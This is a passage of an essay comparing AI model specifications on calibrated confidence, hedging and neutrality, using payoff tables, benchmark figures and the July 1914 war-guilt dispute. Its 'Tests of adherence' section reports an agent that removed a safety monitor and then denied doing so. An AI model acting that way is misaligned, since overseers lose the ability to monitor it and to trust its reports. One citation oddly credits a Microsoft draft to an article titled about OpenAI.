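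One of the two additions that affect confidence is an instruction to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. This gives some support to the view that models should express confidence differently in different fields, at least in wording. A model drafting a chapter for a historian could be expected to name the colleagues who disagree, as historians do, and one reporting a measurement to a physicist to give the uncertainty in the last digits. The instruction doesn't change how often a claim with 80% confidence should be right.

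The other addition concerns the model's memory of earlier conversations. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the model must separate what a user actually said from what it inferred, and must not make unsupported claims about what it has stored or forgotten. Historians similarly ask where a piece of information came from. For example, the model should be more confident that a user has pandas 2.3 if the user said so than if it inferred the version from their code.

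### What the ranking of answers implies

The 2025 text ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is reasonable, but it isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which a ranking doesn't show.

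Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. These values are only illustrative. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

$$\text{plain} = p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

$$\text{hedged} = 0.8p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.3p - 0.5$$

and zero for no answer.

| Confidence | Plain answer | Hedged answer | No answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.10 | −0.11 | 0 | No answer |
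| 60% | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0 | Hedge |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0 | Hedge |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 | Plain |

With these payoffs, the model should stay silent when *p* is below about 38%, because the expected payoff of a hedged answer, 1.3*p* − 0.5, is then negative. It should hedge between 38% and about 88%, and answer plainly above that, where the expected payoff of a plain answer, 3*p* − 2, is higher than that of a hedged one.

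The thresholds depend on the stakes. Suppose a model is 70% sure that text columns in a user's version of pandas have the type `object`. The user may want the answer for a quiz, for ordinary work, or for a script that will overwrite the only copy of a table.

| Use of the answer | Hedged wrong answer | Confident wrong answer | Hedge above | Answer plainly above | Best choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
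| Quiz | −0.2 | −0.5 | 20% | 60% | Plain |
| Ordinary work | −0.5 | −2 | 38% | 88% | Hedge |
| Script that overwrites data | −2 | −10 | 71% | 98% | No answer |

The model is 70% confident in all three cases, and it would be miscalibrated if it changed that number to suit the stakes. The stakes should affect how it responds. In the last case, instead of answering, it could ask the user to run `df.dtypes` first.

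The stakes also vary within a subject. Most mistakes about history do users little harm, but a false statement that a living person informed for the secret police could ruin that person. A rule that set one confidence threshold for history and another for software would therefore be wrong for some claims in both fields.

The payoffs also depend on readers. A hedge is worth using only if it makes a wrong answer much less harmful. If people ignore "I think", a hedged wrong answer might cost 1.8 points, nearly as much as a confident one. The order of the five outcomes stays the same, but hedging is then never the best choice: the model should answer plainly above 67% and otherwise say nothing. More generally, hedging has a place only when

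$$\text{cost of a hedged error} < \text{value of a hedged right answer} \times \text{cost of a confident error}$$

with a confident right answer worth 1. In the first example, 0.5 is well below 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. This is another reason to measure what users do after they read a hedge.

Training a model on human ratings can reward overconfidence. The ranking is based on outcomes, so a rater who sees one correct answer should prefer the version without a hedge, even if the model was guessing. Over 100 answers at 60% confidence, plain wording would score −20 points and hedged wording 28, but a rater who sees only the 60 correct answers would reward the plain wording every time. To apply the ranking properly, trainers have to include the wrong answers or compare the wording with an estimate of how likely the model was to be right.

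The ranking is also coarse, since it treats a claim at 40% and one at 85% alike. It can't govern interpretive claims because it needs an answer that someone can grade.

### Explicit confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with 10% confidence in an answer raises its expected score by giving it, because a wrong answer loses no points. A model trained to follow OpenAI's ranking would therefore score lower on leaderboards than one that always guessed.

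Two of OpenAI's own models show the size of the effect. In September 2025 the company published these results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score by accuracy | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score with payoffs of 1, 0 and −2 | −0.30 | −1.26 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it scores far worse under the illustrative payoffs when every answer is counted as plain, because it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Both models score below zero, so both answered too often for those stakes.

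Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence target in each question, with a matching penalty for errors. By their formula, a penalty of 2 points corresponds to a target of 67%, the same confidence at which a plain answer starts to do better than no answer in the first example. The Model Spec's ranking adds the option of hedging, which replaces that single threshold with two, at 38% and 88%.

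A model is easier to test when it is given a confidence target than when it has to judge the stakes itself. If it declines a question at 80% confidence, a tester who doesn't know what penalty it assumed can't tell whether it was too cautious. If the stated target was 75%, the tester knows it should have answered. The tester can also ask the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets a larger share of those right, as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call a model that passes this test behaviourally calibrated.

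Real users don't supply confidence targets, so a specification still has to tell the model how to estimate the stakes. A developer could extend the method by writing two targets into each product's instructions, one for answering at all and one for answering without hedging. A medical service might set these at 70% and 98%.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and the US government

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec may have widened the gap. The constitution requires Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The rule against conveying too little confidence is useful because it makes needless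 hedging a breach of honesty as well as a fault of style. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

It asks for this even when the evidence conflicts with an official scientific or government body. The case for such a rule is strong in history, because governments have often published false accounts of their own conduct, as France did in the Yellow Book of 1914. A model that deferred to official accounts of Tiananmen Square would leave out the massacre.

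The obvious danger is that a model will favor its own view over that of a panel of specialists who have read all the trials. But an official body's position is evidence too. If a model and a medical panel have disagreed 100 times and the panel was right in 90, a calibrated model should give its own view about a 10% chance of being right the next time they disagree, unless it has a particular reason to think the case is different. Read this way, the rule mostly leads a model to agree with competent bodies and lets it disagree with incompetent or dishonest ones, provided it can tell them apart.

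Under the constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state the conclusion plainly, even if it is unwelcome.

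A US executive order of July 2025 also addressed honesty in AI models. It set two principles for the systems that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, a language model must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order cited as a failure a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Those facts were settled, so the example gives little guidance on disputed questions. The phrase "incomplete or contradictory" describes the evidence on what German leaders wanted in July 1914 quite well, but it fits less well where historians accept the same evidence and weigh it differently.

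In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its own rulebook, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. That ranking is mainly about actions, so it wouldn't settle how sure a model should sound about the events of 1914, but it does affect claims that can go out of date. If a model could find out which release a user runs only by getting around a restriction, it would have to leave the question open and tell the user so.

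### One disputed question under each document

Suppose a student asks whether Germany was mainly to blame for the First World War.

| Document | What the answer would need | What the model must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025 | The significant views with their strongest arguments, given space according to acceptance and evidence | Whose acceptance counts, and whether "blame" makes this a moral question on which it takes no side |
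| Model Spec, October 2026 | An objective approach, honesty about uncertainty, and attention to relevant professional norms | Whether a student's question calls for historians' norms |
| Claude's constitution | Confidence that matches the evidence for each part, and balance where values differ or evidence is ambiguous | When the evidence is clear enough to drop the balance |
| US executive order | Historical accuracy, and acknowledgement of gaps and contradictions in the sources | How to treat historians who disagree about the same sources |

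An answer would satisfy all four if it stated the blank cheque as fact, attributed the main positions to Fischer, Clark and Clark's critics, and described the evidence for each. "Germany, 90%" would fail on every count because it puts a single figure on a mixture of fact, causal judgement and moral judgement. Under Claude's constitution, the model would still have to look at the evidence, even though the Treaty of Versailles gave an official verdict.

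The documents differ when the student insists on a one-word answer. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user tells the model that it has to pick a side in an unspecified debate, and the model tosses an imaginary coin in the approved reply. That is a harmless way to avoid giving an opinion on a matter of values. It would be a mistake for July 1914, because a coin gives "Germany planned the war from 1912" the same chance as its denial, when the evidence favors the denial. Claude's constitution fits this case better because it asks the model not to convey less confidence than it has, and a random answer would convey much less confidence in the denial. The model could reply that one word isn't enough to answer the question, then say which part of the answer is well supported.

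A small change to a question can change what the documents require. "Did Germany promise to support Austria-Hungary?" has a plain answer under all four. "Did German leaders want a European war?" calls for an answer that describes the dispute and the ambiguous telegrams. "Was it wrong to risk one?" calls for a moral standard. A student could ask all three in one conversation, and a model that used the same level of confidence for all of history would get at least one of them wrong.

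### Objections to these rules

The most common complaint about models that follow such rules is that they retreat to "it's a complex question". OpenAI marked that reply as a violation when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, but that question is easy to answer without a rule. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the new examples in the October 2026 version. In many of them, several considerations all support the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. The three questions about 1914 would teach more, because they look alike but need different treatment. As a crude test, a trainer can also check whether an answer about a historical dispute would apply equally well to an unrelated event, such as the fall of Rome, which would mean that it says nothing specific about the dispute.

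It is harder to write a rule against false neutrality. Both companies forbid it, and the harm of giving a rejected view equal space is familiar from journalism. OpenAI conceded in its 2025 commentary that its approach might be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong, but answered that an assistant should assist humanity and not shape it. That answer is incomplete because neutrality can also shape people's views. A model that describes two views of a massacre evenly influences what the reader thinks is open to debate. OpenAI also held that refusing to discuss a subject supports the status quo, and by the same reasoning neutrality can support it too. A narrower defence of neutrality is better. A model talks to a vast number of people, and where they differ only in their values, it has no evidence that would entitle it to move them all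 in one direction.

The most serious objection is that the company decides what counts as contested. Under the 2025 text, a model should answer without qualification where there is no "valid opposing perspective", so someone has to judge which perspectives are valid. OpenAI treated euthanasia as contested and slavery as not. Few people would disagree with either judgment, but many historical questions are harder to classify.

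Publishing the specification partly answers this objection, because outsiders can read the text and object to it. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the new version. But outsiders can't see every judgement trainers make when they apply the text. Handing the decision to a government wouldn't remove the problem. The US order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is a contested judgement, and China's government keeps 1989 out of textbooks.

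A better reply is to tie the decision to something outside the company. A model can treat a historical question as disputed when specialists who accept the same evidence defend different answers in published work, and as settled when one side has to ignore or falsify evidence. The court found against David Irving on that ground. This test won't decide every case, and it relies on specialists being free to publish, but an outsider can check how the company applied it.

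### A draft rule

A developer could combine the better parts of these documents in a rule like this:

1. Use one scale of confidence for every subject. A claim at 80% should be right four times in five.
2. Decide whether to answer, hedge or answer plainly from that confidence and from the harm an error would do. Don't change the confidence to fit the harm.
3. When in doubt about something that matters to the user, name the cause: your memory, the age of your information, the evidence itself, or an unclear request.
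4. If the claim may have changed, check it. If you can't, give the date or version for which you believe it.
5. If informed experts dispute an interpretation, say exactly what they dispute, who holds each main view and what evidence divides them. Say which view is better supported, if one is. Attach a probability only to a claim that someone could check.
6. Separate value judgements from the facts around them, and name the standard that they depend on.

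The first two clauses apply in the same way to every claim, while the others depend on the kind of claim. None of the clauses mentions a discipline. Trainers would need examples for each clause, preferably in groups of closely related questions, like the three about 1914. The second clause also needs payoffs or targets for the specific product.

The fifth clause is the most likely to go wrong. It requires a model to name historians and evidence, which the model may invent. The third clause therefore has to apply here too, so a model that isn't sure Clark made an argument should say so. The fifth clause also lets the model call one view better supported, which some users will see as taking a side. Without that permission, the model would present Fischer's claims about 1912 and July 1914 as equally well supported.

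### Tests of adherence

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Models can break even simpler rules than those about hedging, such as not misreporting their own actions. Constantin says that, a week before the October revision, OpenAI had described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

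*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) systematically checked whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. It split the guidelines into more than 100 statements and generated questions to test each one. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Each developer's own model judged the answers, so a perfect score would have shown only that the developer's models were consistent with each other.

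Specifications can also be too vague to test. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 leading models a large set of requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness and business success. The models' responses diverged sharply in over 70,000 cases. When three models graded whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec, their grades agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same passage differently. If capable readers can't agree whether an answer breaks a rule, someone has to rewrite the rule before more training on it will help.

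Anthropic tested its models for political balance in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposite political sides. An automated grader judged Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, but found that it acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28% of answers. A good model could produce both figures, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case. The results show that "balanced" needs a definition before anyone can measure it, since a model can treat both sides alike without telling either about the other's arguments.

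These tests compared models' behaviour with rules or with other behaviour, but didn't check whether the models' confidence was justified. A model could pass all of them while giving 90% confidence to claims that were right 60% of the time. A test of the draft rule would need to check both whether a model followed the rule and whether its confidence was justified. For the first clause, a tester would compute calibration on questions with answer keys in each field. For the fifth, the tester could have historians mark answers to groups of related questions, without knowing which model wrote them, and record how often a model hedged about the blank cheque itself or stated the motive behind it as fact.
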